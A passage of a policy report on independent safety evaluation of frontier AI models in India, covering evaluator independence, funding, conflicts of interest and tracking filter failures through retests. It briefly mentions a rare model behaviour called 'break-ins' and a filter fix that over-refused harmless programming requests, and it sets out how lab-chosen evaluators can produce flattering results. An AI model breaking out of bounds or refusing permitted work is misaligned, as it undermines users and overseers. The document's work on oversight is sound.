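| OpenAI's IndQA | Indian experts, then OpenAI's selection | OpenAI, presumably | OpenAI ran the tests itself | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| MLCommons' picture benchmark | MLCommons and regional partners | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | MLCommons, presumably | Undisclosed |

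The two governments' agreements answer fewer of the questions than some of the Indian projects do. Samiksha, which no ministry backs, has at least produced a method and a leaderboard that others can criticise.

Samiksha, IndQA and the work with Karya give Indians the most influence over the choice of questions, but none of these is known to give them more than a model's finished answers. CERT-In has a model that ordinary customers cannot get, but mainly for searching software. None of these arrangements is known to let an Indian team write its own tests and run them with evaluator access.

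None of the published terms in the table allows a bad test result to delay a model's release. A government could ask for less than a veto, such as a requirement that the lab answer every serious finding in writing before release. The lab could still release the model, but it could not later claim that it was unaware of the findings.

### Can an evaluation be independent if the lab supports it?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff.

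METR is funded by donations, so this criticism is about much more than fees. Whoever funds it, an evaluator that needs a lab's permission to do its main work has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

When a lab chooses its own evaluators, the published results can be too mild even if every evaluator is honest. Five honest evaluators might find 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 faults in the same model. If the lab keeps inviting back the one that finds 10, every published report will be truthful, but the public will see only the most flattering of the five assessments. Reuters reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

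Outsiders cannot test a closed model properly without the lab's help. An evaluator who refused all such help would be free of the lab's influence but would know little more about the model than a customer does.

A lab must give testers access, but that does not mean it must also pay them or approve their report. Transluce has shown that an evaluator can work inside a lab without a fee, although OpenAI still approves which Transluce staff may enter.

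An Indian institute would probably have to accept free computing credits from the lab, because by the earlier estimate, one search for a behaviour as rare as Anthropic's break-ins would cost more than the Mission's whole safety strand gets in an average year. The institute should get a fixed amount in advance, so that the lab cannot cut the supply if testing goes badly for it.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the initial money coming from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. This would make evaluators less dependent on the labs they test. The companies would still share an interest in lenient tests, so somebody outside the industry should choose who gets the grants.

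A legal right of access would reduce the dependence further, though perhaps not quickly. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but it has struggled to get that access, including to Mythos, Constantin reports.

The objection is therefore decisive when the lab picks the evaluator, pays it and approves the report. It is much weaker when the lab supplies access and computing for a fixed period, while a public body pays the testers and decides what to publish. India could afford a small team on those terms, and that team would learn more than a fully independent institute with only a customer account.

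### Staff who move between labs and public bodies

Staff moves between AI labs and government are normal and do not show that anyone has acted improperly. People who know how to test frontier models often learned at a lab, and a public institute that refused to hire them would lose much of the available expertise. Labs hire from governments because they need people who understand regulation. Readers of an evaluation still need to know about these moves, because a tester may go easy on former colleagues without realising it.

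The labs also worry about evaluators moving between organisations. Reuters reports that they discussed stopping evaluators from working inside two labs at once, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A cool-off period can help with both trade secrets and conflicts of interest, because by the time it ends, the secrets an evaluator has seen may be out of date and old loyalties have had time to fade.

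A short public register would cover most conflicts of interest at India's institute. Each tester and official who negotiates with labs would list recent employers, shares and any job offer under discussion. A tester who left a lab last year could then work on other companies' models, and one who still held shares in a lab would sell them or stay out of its tests. Members of advisory committees should follow the same rule, since they influence which tests the government asks for.

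### Failures found, fixes made, retests passed

Evaluators can judge a collaboration better by following a specific failure, such as a harmful request in Hindi that the filter lets through, until somebody has tested the repair. Meetings and signed documents are easy to count, but they do not show that a model has become safer.

The dispute over Fable 5 went through all these stages within weeks, though the repair also blocked more harmless programming requests.

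A collaboration can make a lab's risk report more accurate, which is a real gain, without changing the model. METR issued two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because it expected the company to revise the report (METR, 2026). The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that the public version omits and answers to more than two dozen questions.

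In a hypothetical Indian test of the filter, the team sends 400 harmful requests in Hindi and 60 get through, or 15 per cent. The lab retrains the filter, which then blocks 57 of those 60, or 95 per cent. The lab may have trained the filter on those same 60 requests, which would inflate that figure, so the team writes 400 new ones. Of these, 24 get through, or 6 per cent. The failure rate has fallen by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If refusals of harmless requests have meanwhile risen from 2 to 8 per cent, the record should include that too.

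The value of a collaboration also depends on what the lab would have found without it. Before the test, the lab could give a neutral party a sealed list of the kinds of failure it already knows about. Suppose the list has 50 entries and the Indian team finds 30 kinds of failure, 15 of which are on the list. The other 15 are the team's contribution. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure exist. The team found 15 of the lab's 50, or 30 per cent, so if it finds other failures at the same rate, its 30 finds suggest about 100 in all. Together the two sides know of 65, which leaves about 35 that neither has found. The true number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the failures that are easiest to find.

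The number of failures found may reflect how thoroughly a model was tested as well as how good it is. If testing under an Indian agreement had found no failures after a year, the more likely explanation would be that the testing was weak. Garg and colleagues found a wide gap between English and Kannada in an open model without an agreement with a lab.
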